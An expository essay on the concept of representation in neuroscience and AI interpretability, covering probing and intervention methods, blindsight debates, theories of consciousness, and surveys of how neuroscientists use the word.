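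Negation doesn't reveal every confusion of this kind. The state might track whether people commonly say something, in which case the probe will misclassify popular myths, such as the claim that we use only a tenth of our brains. Even a probe that detects truth perfectly may not detect what the model holds true. If the model is right about every statement in the set, the true statements are the same ones the model holds true, and the researcher can separate the two properties only with statements that the model gets wrong.

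Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a suspected confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states at the same position, so that only position could predict the labels. All 50 probes discussed in the main text outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

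### Changing the internal state

Even when a probe detects the right feature, the network may not use it. Researchers can test this by changing the state and observing the effect on the output, which is much easier in a network than in a brain. They can delete the part of the activity the probe relies on, shift the activity in the direction the probe associates with a label, or replace the activity with that from another run.

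In the truth example, the two hypotheses lead to different predictions about such a change. Suppose the researcher gives the model the sentence "Paris is not in France" and pushes the hidden layer in the direction that the probe associates with "true". If the direction stands for truth, the model should become more likely to accept the sentence. If it stands for how familiar the pairing of Paris and France is, the model should assign a higher probability to Paris being in France, and so become less likely to accept the sentence. Sentences without a negation would not distinguish the hypotheses, because under either one the push would make the model more likely to accept "Paris is in Japan".

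Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Biases*, adopt a working rule from neuroscience that a pattern of activity represents something to the extent that one can reliably decode that thing from the activity and that changing the activity changes behaviour in the expected way. Any feature of a film review that a probe can find in a BERT with random weights meets the first condition. But this network has no behaviour related to sentiment, so there is no expected change in behaviour to test for.

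Interventions can mislead too. *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. The information may also lie along other directions, so a researcher who has deleted one should train a new probe to check whether the information is gone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a deletion sometimes leaves the output unchanged because other parts of the network compensate, and that replacing some of the activity sometimes gives the expected output only by activating a pathway the network would not normally use. It also cites earlier studies reporting that some causal methods can produce explanations even of random networks. The paper attributes many of these failures to large networks having several pathways that could each produce the same output, so different explanations can fit the same interventions. It recommends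 making more specific changes and comparing the results with those from random networks.

### Weak signals that matter

When there is no obvious feature to probe for, researchers often look first at the strongest patterns in a layer's activity. This assumes that the features behind most of the variation are the most important. Lampinen and colleagues review experiments in which that assumption fails.

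In one experiment, a network received 32 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and had two outputs. The easy output copied one of the inputs. The hard output had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both tasks and made no mistakes on new examples. But in the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance in the activity, and the hard one for about 5%.

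If the inputs are random and independent, each answer carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and the layer shares that full bit with each of them. A weighted sum can also extract both answers, since that is how the network produces its outputs. Mutual information and usable information are therefore the same for both features, while variance makes one look ten times as important as the other. The dependence view does better here than a common practice in neuroscience because it ignores the size of a signal. This is a weakness when the view counts trivial dependences, but an advantage when an important dependence produces little activity.

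Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance mainly to two causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the activity. Training the network on the hard task first reduced the imbalance. A network can also compute the hard feature in several ways, so the activity that serves it is spread over more patterns.

The imbalance also affects comparisons between networks. One common method treats two networks as similar if the same pairs of inputs produce similar states in both. By this method, a network that had learned both tasks looked much like one that had learned only the easy task and very unlike one that had learned only the hard task. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less like each other than like networks trained on easier ones. As an extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, which allows a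 computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. There, the arrangement of the states might reveal nothing about the calculation.

### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman offers a fuller account, on which an internal state R of a system represents a feature if all of the following conditions hold. R carries information about the feature, and the system can exploit that information. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in the circumstances. R also plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether each condition is necessary.

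A map of Toronto illustrates these conditions. Someone who navigates by the map exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but the traveller does nothing that concerns ink, so the map doesn't count as representing ink under these conditions. The behaviour need not be successful. A traveller who always holds the map upside down will reliably get lost, but Yetman thinks it would be absurd to conclude that he has no map.

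Yetman argues that large language models sometimes meet these conditions, so that representations, and not just memorized answers, partly explain their behaviour. To show that a system can exploit information, researchers would normally change the state and check that behaviour related to the feature changes in a way that fits its content. If the hidden layer in the truth example tracked only familiar pairs, shifting its state towards "true" would fail this check on negated sentences.

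The conditions also exclude the random networks and the random labels, because in both cases the network carries information it does not use. A random BERT carries information about sentiment, but this does not enable any robust behaviour related to sentiment. ELMo's first layer carries information about the labels that Hewitt and Liang invented, but nothing ELMo does is related to those labels.

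The four conditions do not seem to rule out raw pixels as representations of cats. Suppose the first layer of a cat classifier just copies the photograph. This layer carries information about cats, the later layers use that information, and the network's ability to recognize cats depends on it. If we replaced the layer's activity with a copy of a dog photograph, the answer would change from "cat" to "dog", as it should. So the first layer seems to meet all four conditions, even though a weighted sum of its activity could extract little or nothing about cats. To say that only the later layers represent cats, we would need a further requirement about the format of the information.

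Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, excluded copies of the input in a different way. They count only the information that a system's internal states M share with the environment E over and above what its sensors S already provide:

I(E;M|S).

If representation is measured as the information a system's internal states carry about the world beyond what its current sensor readings provide, a camera scores zero, because the light on its sensor determines everything it stores. To see when other systems score higher, Marstaller and colleagues simulated the evolution of small networks that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The networks had four sensors with a blind spot in the middle, so most sensor readings could come from either kind of block. A network therefore did better if it stored information from earlier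 readings. As the networks evolved, their internal states came to carry more information about the blocks that the current readings did not provide.

By the measure of Marstaller and colleagues, the hidden layers of an ordinary image classifier represent nothing. The photograph determines their activity, so once we know the photograph, knowing their activity adds no information about the world. This is true even of a trained network that recognizes cats in new photographs, because the weights stay the same from one photograph to the next. The dependence view, by contrast, counts every such layer as a representation unless it is constant. For a language model, the result depends on what we treat as its sensors. If they include all the text so far, its hidden layers also score zero. If they include only the latest word, whatever the hidden layers retain about the earlier words can count.

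## Blindsight, and what dependence says about consciousness

A network's hidden layer can carry information about a photograph without anyone supposing that the network sees it. Something similar seems to happen in some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. They say they see nothing in one half of the visual field, but when experimenters make them guess what is there, they do far better than chance. Lawrence Weiskrantz named this condition blindsight.

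GY, the most studied blindsight patient, was injured in a traffic accident when he was eight. The injury destroyed nearly all of his left primary visual cortex, which serves the right half of the visual field. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, quotes him as saying, "I've lost all the vision to my right." As a boy he often walked into lamp-posts. When researchers flashed a bright spot in the right half of his visual field, he consistently reported seeing nothing, except near the centre and along the vertical midline.

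His results are very different when he has to choose between two answers. In one task, a spot moves in one of two directions and GY says which, guessing if necessary. In some conditions he is right almost every time. In a version described in *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996), GY used two keys to give the direction and two more to indicate whether he had any experience of the spot, however slight. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no experience but still judged the direction well. When researchers lowered the contrast, his reports of awareness fell sharply while his accuracy stayed high. When the spot moved fast, he sometimes said he knew something had moved, and which way, but had not seen it.

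Suppose a patient picks the right one of two equally likely directions of movement on 90% of trials, with errors equally common for both. His answers then carry as much information about the direction as the 90% cell carried about the lamp, and some state of his brain must carry at least as much. On the dependence view, that state represents the direction. It also seems to qualify at Baker and colleagues' stricter levels, because the information is relevant to the task, his brain can read it, and it affects which key he presses. If he really has no experience of the movement, then a state can carry information and guide behaviour without being conscious.

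Monkeys without the primary visual cortex on one side behave similarly. In an experiment by Cowey and Stoerig that Weiskrantz reviews, the monkeys could accurately locate patches of light in the affected half of the visual field. The researchers also taught them, using the unaffected half, to press a separate panel when no light appeared. When a light appeared in the affected half, the monkeys pressed the "no light" panel.

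### Phillips's challenge

Phillips argues that blindsight is conscious vision of a poor and unusual kind, which patients are too cautious to report. His argument relies on signal detection theory, in which every trial produces an internal signal whose strength varies at random. A stimulus raises the average strength by an amount d′, measured in standard deviations. Someone deciding whether a stimulus was present says yes only if the signal exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. But someone deciding which of two intervals contained the stimulus can choose the one with the stronger signal.

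For example, let d′ be 1.5, and let the criterion be 2 standard deviations above the midpoint between the average signals with and without a stimulus. The observer will say yes on only 11% of trials with a stimulus and 0.3% of trials without one. In the two-interval task, however, the probability of a correct choice is

Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(1.06) = 0.86,

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The same weak signal produces near-total denial in one task and good performance in the other. The high criterion is realistic, since Azzopardi and Cowey estimated GY's at about 2 when he had to say yes or no and about 0 when he chose between intervals.

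This does not show that the signal is conscious, but it removes one reason to think it isn't. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* describes the same objection to unconscious perception in general, that people unsure whether they saw something tend to report that they didn't. Evidence from some patients also supports Phillips more directly. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual findings with a patient called GR, but a third experiment suggested that her successes came from degraded conscious vision.

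### Whether caution explains the reports

Some of the evidence is harder to explain by caution. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, discuss an experiment in which Persaud and colleagues used weaker stimuli in GY's good field to make him equally accurate in both fields. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and only 3% in the blind one. He was equally willing to bet on his answers in both fields, so a general reluctance to commit can't explain the difference. His bets also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well in the blind field, where he seemed to know that he usually did well but not on which trials.

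Phillips replies that equal accuracy doesn't imply similar experiences. A colour-blind person and someone who can't recognize shapes may both know when to stop at a traffic light, one from the position of the light and the other from its colour. If GY's experiences in the blind field are strange enough, he might not count them as seeing even when they guide his answers. Michel and Lau consider this ad hoc unless Phillips can say how the experiences differ. They accept that GY may sometimes be vaguely aware that something is there, but he could not tell from this which way it moved.

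They also question whether every criterion concerns what a person is willing to say. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but we don't have faint experiences of elephants each time. The brain may therefore have a threshold for experience as well as one for answering yes, and a signal below the threshold for experience could still guide a guess. Some evidence suggests that perception can shift a criterion. When researchers altered activity in the visual cortex of mice, the criterion changed, with little effect on sensitivity. The mice couldn't predict which trials would be affected, so they were unlikely to be changing their strategy. But signal detection theory alone can't determine which threshold explains GY's answers.

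Another dispute concerns stationary stimuli. If a single signal underlies both the yes-or-no task and the two-interval task, sensitivity in one should predict sensitivity in the other. This holds for GY when stimuli move, but when they are still he does better in the two-interval task than his yes-or-no answers predict. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys with damage to one side of the brain, but not when faint stimuli appeared in the unaffected half of the visual field.

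Phillips adopts an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested, which is that GY's criterion shifts from trial to trial. If it varies with standard deviation s, his apparent sensitivity in the yes-or-no task falls to

d′ / √(1 + s²).

With d′ = 1.5 and s = 1, this is 1.06. The two-interval task is unaffected because it doesn't need a criterion. Michel and Lau accept that the criterion may shift, but suggest it shifts because GY has no experience of stationary stimuli to anchor it. The same statistics therefore fit both views.

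GY's mistakes also have two possible explanations. Persaud and Cowey showed him a pattern in either the upper or the lower part of his blind field and asked him to name the part where it was *not*. At high contrast, he named its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him where it was (64%). They concluded that the information was unconscious, since otherwise he would have used it to avoid naming the pattern's location. Phillips suggests that GY chose the part with the stronger signal unless he thought he had seen the pattern, which would produce the same errors. He also asks why unconscious information should be available for a slow, voluntary choice but not for following a simple instruction to choose the other part.

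Studies of other patients have not settled the question. Phillips cites *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) as evidence that awareness rises with performance. Michel and Lau point out that the patient performed at chance in four of the five tasks but reported awareness more than half the time. In *The nature of blindsight* (2022), Derrien, Garric and colleagues describe a condition they call "blindsense", in which patients accurately report feeling that something is present but perform at chance when they have to choose between answers. They found it in half of their patients but say it needs further confirmation. If blindsense is real, reports and forced choices can each carry information that the other lacks.

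Michel and Lau seem right that general caution can't explain the gap between 43% and 3%, but they concede that single patients are hardly ever decisive. If Phillips is right, blindsight doesn't show that people can deliberately use visual information without being conscious of what they see. We don't need blindsight to support the weaker claim that a state can carry information and affect the body without being conscious. For example, receptors in artery walls register blood pressure and help regulate the heartbeat, but we don't feel our blood pressure rise and fall. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* adds that machines can discriminate between stimuli without apparent consciousness, and that with enough trials even a tiny sensitivity becomes statistically significant.

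### Two ways to build consciousness from representation

Many philosophers hope to explain consciousness in terms of representation. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the person also represents herself as being in that state. In David Rosenthal's version, this further representation is a thought. A woman may be afraid without being conscious of it, and her fear becomes conscious when she has the thought that she is afraid. This thought need not itself be conscious, so the theory does not require an endless series of further thoughts. On the usual reading of blindsight, Rosenthal can say that a state of GY's visual system registers the movement but GY has no thought that he is seeing it.

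First-order theories hold that a conscious experience represents the world or the body, and that no further state has to represent the experience. Dretske defended such a theory in his 1995 book *Naturalizing the Mind*, and Michael Tye published another that year. On both theories, what it is like to see a ripe tomato depends on the colour and shape that the experience represents. Unconscious states can represent colours and shapes too, so both theories also need an account of what role a state must play in the mind to be an experience. Tye requires the state to be ready to affect beliefs and desires. He can say that GY's visual state fails this test, because GY thinks he is guessing and doesn't come to believe that the spot moved left.

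### If "represents" means only "depends on"

If "represents" in Rosenthal's theory meant only statistical dependence, a frightened person's heart rate would be a higher-order representation of her fear, because it depends on the fear. Her fear would then be conscious as soon as it affected her heart rate. This conclusion comes from using the broadest concept of representation in a theory that needs a much narrower one, and neither Rosenthal nor Baker and colleagues hold it.

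The inference has an even stranger result for blindsight. When GY presses the correct key, the brain activity that moves his finger depends on the visual state that registered the spot. The motor activity would therefore represent the visual state and make it conscious. GY would be conscious of the spot's movement just because his brain used the information, and the usual reading of blindsight would be impossible. Requiring both states to be in the brain would exclude the heartbeat but not this case. Because dependence is symmetric, the visual state would also make the motor activity conscious.

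Two connected neurons could meet such a condition. In 2007, Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner published a related argument, which they called the small network argument. They argued that just a few neurons can satisfy most models of consciousness, so we must either accept that such small networks are conscious or conclude that the models leave something out. They were criticizing models of consciousness in general, not the dependence view, but dependence is an especially easy condition for a small network to meet.

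Rosenthal's own conditions block the inference. The higher-order state must be a thought that one is oneself in a certain state, and a fast pulse is not a thought. The thought must also not seem to the person to rest on inference. If a woman notices her racing pulse and works out that she must be frightened, her conclusion represents her fear but doesn't make it conscious in the relevant sense. Similarly, a patient who accepts his analyst's theory that he is angry with his father may still not feel the anger.

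Higher-order thoughts can also be wrong. A person might think she is seeing red when her visual system has registered orange, or no colour at all. Critics regard such cases as a difficulty for Rosenthal's theory, but it at least allows us to call the thought false. Mutual information gives us no way to do that, for the same reason that we couldn't use it to decide whether the fusiform face area's response to an electrical outlet was a mistake.

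GY's bets show how much the added conditions matter. If the bets carry any information about whether his visual system got the direction right, the brain state behind them represents, on the dependence reading, how well his visual system is doing. For Rosenthal, this would not be enough, because a person can be confident in a guess without thinking he sees anything.

First-order theories face the same problem. If any state that depends on a feature were an experience of it, a racing pulse would be an experience of both excitement and exertion. Dretske excludes the pulse by requiring that the state belong to a system, such as one of the senses, whose function is to supply information about the feature. Blood-pressure receptors have such a function too, so he also requires the information to be available to the parts of the mind that form beliefs. Tye's theory adds that the content must allow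 a person to see a shade of red for which she has no concept, and to have an experience of something red when nothing red is there. Dependence alone doesn't explain how a hallucination can have this content.

Availability for belief may still not be enough for consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a blindsight patient who has learned to prompt himself to guess. The patient finds himself knowing what is in his blind field but has no visual experience there. Block did not claim that such patients exist. If one is possible, a first-order theorist needs to say what this patient's visual information lacks. Tye could say that the information reaches the patient only as a belief, without the more detailed, nonconceptual content of normal vision.

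Baker and colleagues accept that none of their three levels distinguishes conscious from unconscious states. Their example is blindsight, which they follow the usual reading in treating as a case where unconscious visual representations can shape behaviour. They conclude that a representational theory of consciousness needs either a concept of representation beyond the three levels or an account of the conditions under which representations become conscious. Rosenthal, Dretske and Tye all offer such conditions.

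Baker and colleagues similarly concede that a system could plausibly have representations at all three levels without having a mind, or without understanding or believing anything. They mention large language models, which many researchers think do not understand language even if they have internal representations of it. When we say that a person can represent what "unicorn" means, we may be describing an ability that still needs explaining, and finding an internal state that depends on the word would not by itself explain it.

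## What scientists mean by "represents" and the conditions they add

Philosophers who want to explain thought or consciousness add conditions to statistical dependence, but working scientists might be content with dependence alone. Baker and colleagues consider the dependence view fairly common in machine learning. They are more cautious about neuroscientists, many of whom collect the kind of evidence the view calls for but may not hold it. Researchers have asked neuroscientists about this in two surveys and an informal poll.

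### Asking for a definition

For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) emailed 266 researchers whose recent papers used "representation" to mean standing for something in the world. About half studied place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The others used multivariate pattern analysis, in which researchers train a classifier to tell from a brain scan what a person is seeing or doing. Vilarroya asked them for an intuitive definition of representation, whether and how it can be measured, and whether it belongs to single cells or larger networks. He received 102 responses (38%).

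All but one of the respondents thought that a representation involves something neural and something in the environment. Some said that the neural activity points to the environmental feature or carries information about it, and others said that it encodes or mirrors it. Vilarroya thinks most of them could accept that a representation is a pattern of activity that "stands for some environmental feature in the internal workings of the brain". Many would accept any measure of correlation between the activity and the feature, including mutual information. Vilarroya concludes that statistical correlation is "the basis for nearly all uses of representation in neuroscience".

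This concerns how neuroscientists find representations, which may differ from what they think representations are. They may not hold the dependence view, even though this sounds like it. A doctor can diagnose measles from a patient's spots without believing that measles consists of spots. One respondent warned that some supposed representations are informative to the experimenter but have no direct connection with how the brain works. On the dependence view, these would be representations like any others.

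Vilarroya also used the replies and the literature to draw up conditions that most neuroscientists seem to assume. The correlation must be reliable, meaning that it recurs later and with other examples of the same thing. The activity must be able to perform its function when the thing is absent, as when someone remembers a place or plans a route. The feature must mean something to the organism. If a neuron fires only at things that weigh less than 125 grams, then on the dependence view it represents that category. Vilarroya would want independent evidence, perhaps from the animal's behaviour, that the category matters to the animal before accepting this.

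The survey can't show how many neuroscientists hold each view. Vilarroya doesn't report how many respondents gave each kind of definition, and "nearly all uses" is his reading of the replies and the literature, not a count. His email mentioned mutual information and reliable correlations as possible measures. He included these examples because colleagues in a pilot survey had not understood the question, but the examples may have suggested the answers.

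### Asking people to apply the word

People often use a word differently from how they define it. Favela and Machery therefore described experiments to researchers and asked which words they would use for the results (*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, 2023). The analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, out of 736 people who completed the study.

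Each participant read about four experiments, most of which concerned the fusiform face area. They rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, processed it or responded to it. Three of the experiment descriptions came in two versions, and each participant saw only one version of each.

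| What the description said | Neuroscientists' and psychologists' use of "represents" |
|---|---|
| The response came from one neuron, or from a whole area | Almost no difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were more willing to use the word if the area responded only to faces; for neuroscientists the difference was not significant |
| The area responded to faces, or did so as part of a larger network | No difference found |
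| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Both groups were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

When Favela and Machery asked neuroscientists and psychologists whether the brain activity represented the stimulus, they neither agreed nor disagreed on average, and most answers lay near the middle of the scale. They were much more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. Yet a large majority said yes when asked whether cognition involves representations.

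People who held the dependence view should have agreed that an area that responds only to faces represents faces, and should have treated "represents" and "carries information about" as equivalent. But in the first three experiments, ratings for the two phrases differed significantly. The results don't favour a use-based view either, since placing the area in a larger network didn't detectably change whether participants said it represented faces. Participants' reluctance to speak of misrepresentation even fits the dependence view, which doesn't allow for error. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is probably imprecise, and that scientists should consider reforming it or giving it up.

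Some of these results may be due to the examples. The fusiform face area is famous, so participants may have assumed that the rest of the brain uses its activity even when the description didn't mention a network. They may also have seen a single response to a house as noise rather than a mistake. In their *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery accept that participants might answer differently if the descriptions mentioned evolution, and say that only further experiments can settle this. Baker, who is also first author of *Use and usability*, had objected in *Commentary on Favela and Machery* to their calling the wide use of a word "mainstream representationalism" when nobody is sure what the people using it are committed to. For the same reason, it is hard to tell what the large majority meant when they said that cognition involves representations.

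Richmond (2023), another lead author of *Use and usability*, challenged Favela and Machery's conclusion in a commentary with the same title as their paper. Richmond argues that they assume a concept is useful to science only if scientists can sort things with it. But some researchers study misinformation with models of how viruses spread, and others study traffic with the equations for fluids. Asking the traffic researchers whether traffic is a fluid would not tell us how much the equations help. Richmond would rather find out what scientists can predict and explain by describing some activity as a representation.

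This seems a good reply to the proposal to eliminate the concept. But even if the word is useful, it matters what people infer from it. Nobody who reads a paper on traffic flow concludes that cars are liquid, whereas someone who reads that an area represents faces may well conclude that the brain uses that area to recognize them.

### Thinking one thing and publishing another

Baker and colleagues ran their poll at a 2024 conference on cognitive computational neuroscience. They explained their three levels to people who visited their poster, then asked each visitor to place a sticker on a grid. One axis showed how the visitor thinks about representation, and the other showed how the visitor uses the word in published work. Some visitors thought of representations as usable information but used the word in published work for information alone, and some thought of them as states the brain uses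 but used the word in published work for usable information. Nobody used the word at a higher level in published work than in their own thinking.

The poll was small, and Baker and colleagues call it informal and preliminary. The participants had chosen to stop at a poster about representation, had just heard its authors explain the levels, and could presumably see where earlier visitors had put their stickers. We therefore can't infer from it how common the gap is among neuroscientists.

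Baker and colleagues take the one-way pattern as a sign that their levels are meaningful, but the pattern fits less well with their claim that no level is better than another. If the levels were just tools for different jobs, we might expect a few people to think in terms of information and publish on causes. More likely, many researchers want to know what the brain uses, but the evidence they can get is correlational. This suggests that the dependence view describes many neuroscientists' methods more accurately than their beliefs.

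### Correlation, cause and purpose

To claim more than correlation, neuroscientists need to say what else a representation requires. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) proposes four criteria. Suppose some neurons in a mouse fire whenever it sees a predator. Their firing meets the first criterion, correspondence. It meets the second if it helps cause behaviour related to predators, such as running away. It meets the third, exclusivity, if no other activity does the same job, so that blocking the firing would stop the behaviour. The fourth criterion is that the firing has a purpose, which gives a standard for when the firing is an error.

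To show why correspondence is not enough, they give the example of animals that flee when a dark shape grows larger in their view. The activity that causes the flight may correspond perfectly to the pattern of light. But a pattern of light is harmless, and we explain the flight by saying that the animal represents danger. Yetman requires a causal role partly to avoid "panrepresentationalism", the result of counting everything that carries information as a representation.

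Exclusivity is the hardest criterion to justify. If either of two groups of neurons could make the mouse run, Baker, Lansdell and Kording say that neither can count as *the* representation of the predator, though both may belong to a larger one. To check that no such duplicate exists, an experimenter would need to observe almost the whole nervous system, which is currently possible only in small animals such as larval zebrafish. Like Usher's theory, the criterion also seems to disqualify a representation because the brain has a backup for it.

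*Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), the published version of their account, has three parts and omits exclusivity. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, describes the parts as correlation, causation and purpose, each building on the one before. In the mouse example, the purpose of the activity and the running is the mouse's survival. The tone also changed. In the preprint, Baker and co-authors told neuroscientists to consider all four criteria before claiming a representation, whereas Baker told Penn Today that "the end goal is clear communication". By 2026, Baker and a different group of co-authors no longer treated the stricter concepts as better.

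Purpose is also hard to establish. The preprint distinguishes accounts that define purpose by the past, such as Millikan's, from accounts that define it by an organism's present goals. In the second kind, a goal is an outcome that the organism would adjust its behaviour to reach from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This makes it easier to explain how a brain can represent a technology invented ten years ago, but it remains unclear how much flexibility counts as having a goal. Researchers disagree about the purpose of even well-studied brain areas. Some think the primary visual cortex is organized to save energy, others that it prepares for object recognition, and others that it helps the brain judge how certain it should be.

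Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, derives the purpose from the explanation a neuroscientist gives. When we turn our heads, a reflex turns our eyes the other way so that our gaze stays steady. Nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that follows head speed, and the standard explanation of the reflex relies on this. Relative to that explanation, the fibres have the function of tracking head speed, and therefore represent it. If one person's fibres stop tracking it, they misrepresent it, because fibres of that type normally do track it. This is stricter than the dependence view, since the fibres' firing may depend on many things that play no part in the explanation. But it makes representation relative to an explanation, which won't satisfy people who think a brain has its representations whether or not anyone is explaining it.

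Other researchers doubt that causes and purposes are enough to make something a representation. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) argues that a representation must also be able to occur without the thing that usually causes it. This is close to Vilarroya's condition that the activity can perform its function when the thing it represents is absent. When a person in an empty field remembers a rabbit, their brain activity meets this condition because it doesn't depend on a rabbit being there.

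### What a decoder finds and what a brain uses

Requiring a causal role matters most for studies that use decoders, the neuroscientist's version of the probes used on neural networks. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that decoding a feature from brain activity does not show that the brain uses it.

The classifier and the brain may not have access to the same signal. Vilarroya points out that each voxel, the smallest unit of a brain scan, combines the activity of many thousands of neurons, and that the scanner measures blood oxygen rather than neural firing. The classifier weighs the voxels in whatever way gives the best predictions. Nothing guarantees that any part of the brain combines the same activity in the same way.

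The classifier may also succeed by detecting a different feature that correlates with the one being studied. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, considers a study of whether the visual system represents how heavy things are. Heavy and light objects tend to differ in texture, size and shape, so a classifier could tell them apart using activity that depends only on how they look. An experimenter can try to keep these visual features the same, but has to guess which ones matter. This is harder when the feature being studied is abstract, because the brain normally has to infer abstract features from how things look.

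One way to look for evidence that the brain uses information is to compare brain activity with performance. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, scanned people who were sorting objects into categories. Patterns of activity carried information about the category both in early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the retina, and in the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects. In the lateral occipital cortex, but not in the early visual areas, this information was stronger when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes.

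Suppose a person has to choose between two equally common categories. Areas A and B each indicate the right category on 75% of trials, and their errors are independent. Each then shares 0.19 bits of information with the category, so they are equivalent on the dependence view. But if the person's answer always follows A, comparing correct and incorrect answers reveals a difference between the areas. A is right whenever the person is right and wrong whenever the person is wrong, while B is right 75% of the time in both cases.

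The comparison can still mislead, because performance and brain activity may have a common cause. Suppose the person pays attention on half the trials. When she does, each area indicates the right category 90% of the time, and when she doesn't, only 60%. Her answer is still always the category A indicates, whatever B indicates. Since most of her correct answers come from trials on which she was paying attention, B is now right on 78% of the correct trials and on 66% of the others. B predicts her performance even though it has no effect on it. Attention might also explain some of the difference in the lateral occipital cortex in the scanning experiment. And the lack of a difference in early visual areas doesn't show that the brain makes no use of them, since most of what the lateral occipital cortex receives has passed through them.

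Stimulating neurons directly avoids the problem of a common cause. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) trained monkeys to report which way a field of dots was drifting. On some trials, they passed a weak current through clusters of MT neurons that responded best to one direction, which made the monkeys more likely to choose that direction. Because the experimenters decided when to apply the current, a lapse of attention can't explain the result. If the current had merely disrupted the monkeys' vision, it would have increased errors in both directions.

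### What a causal test leaves open

Even this experiment doesn't establish what the neurons represent. Their activity might represent motion across the retina or the motion of objects in the world, and the change in the monkeys' choices fits both. We also can't tell from the choices alone whether the current changed what the monkeys saw or only what they decided. Cruder interventions provide weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke might stop a frog from catching prey, but this would not show that the damaged tissue had represented prey. It would be much better evidence if stimulating just the right neurons made the frog hallucinate a worm, because the frog would then behave as if a worm were there.

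Brooke-Wilson argues that a state can correlate with a property and affect behaviour without representing that property. Suppose the visual system represents texture but not weight, and a person judges that an object is heavy because it looks like rock. A classifier could decode weight from her visual activity, and would tend to be right on the trials when she was right. If an experimenter changed the activity so that the object looked like paper, she would judge it to be lighter. The activity would pass all these tests for representing weight, even though it represented only texture and she inferred the weight from that.

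The combination can also miss representations. The image of a distant car on the retina is small, but we see the car as full-sized. The brain may represent the uncorrected size at an early stage, but if we can't use it in decisions, no test of decisions would reveal it. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorized a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. The person can't yet use the phrase to understand or reply to anyone, but it may become useful later, and a researcher explaining how the person learned the language will want to include it.

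Brooke-Wilson proposes to address this problem by looking for several related representations at once. On the theory he favours, internal states represent things if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. A brain that represents an object's weight should use that representation to predict, for example, how deeply the object will dent a pillow. If researchers could decode both the weight and the predicted dent, they would have stronger evidence that the brain represents weight than if they could decode the weight alone. Texture could still be correlated with both, but as the number of predictions grows, it becomes harder to explain them all by a single property like texture.

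### Several concepts and one word

Pluralists respond to these difficulties by arguing that different purposes can call for different concepts of representation. An engineer who wants a paralysed person to control a robotic arm needs brain activity that carries information about the intended movement. Whether the brain uses this activity matters less, although Baker and colleagues cite research on monkeys suggesting that patterns the brain already uses work best. But someone who wants to explain why a monkey chose the wrong direction needs to know which states affected the choice.

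A dispute that Favela and Machery describe is a good test of this defence. When people think about the meaning of certain words, parts of the brain that control movement sometimes become active. Some researchers conclude that these areas help to represent the concepts, while their critics say the activity is incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can resolve this without a more precise concept of representation. But a pluralist can separate two questions. Both sides can agree that the activity depends on the concept. They disagree only about whether people understand the words less well without the activity, and experiments can test that without a definition of representation.

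This works only if researchers say which question they have answered. Sixteen researchers, led by Francis Fallon and Tomás Ryan, complain in The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?* that when neuroscientists use "representation" for a correlation, it is often unclear what the word adds. They discuss central pattern generators, the circuits that drive rhythmic movements such as walking. Single cells in these circuits can correlate with a leg's position and speed, but the circuit can drive the leg without explicitly representing it. They disagree about how to define representation, so they propose a catalogue of its senses for researchers to choose from.

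Others see advantages in leaving the word vague. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, Favela and Machery have since suggested that it may be acceptable to use the term in slightly different ways, and that this may even help disciplines communicate. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that scientists often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, so defining it too early can suggest more precision than anyone has.

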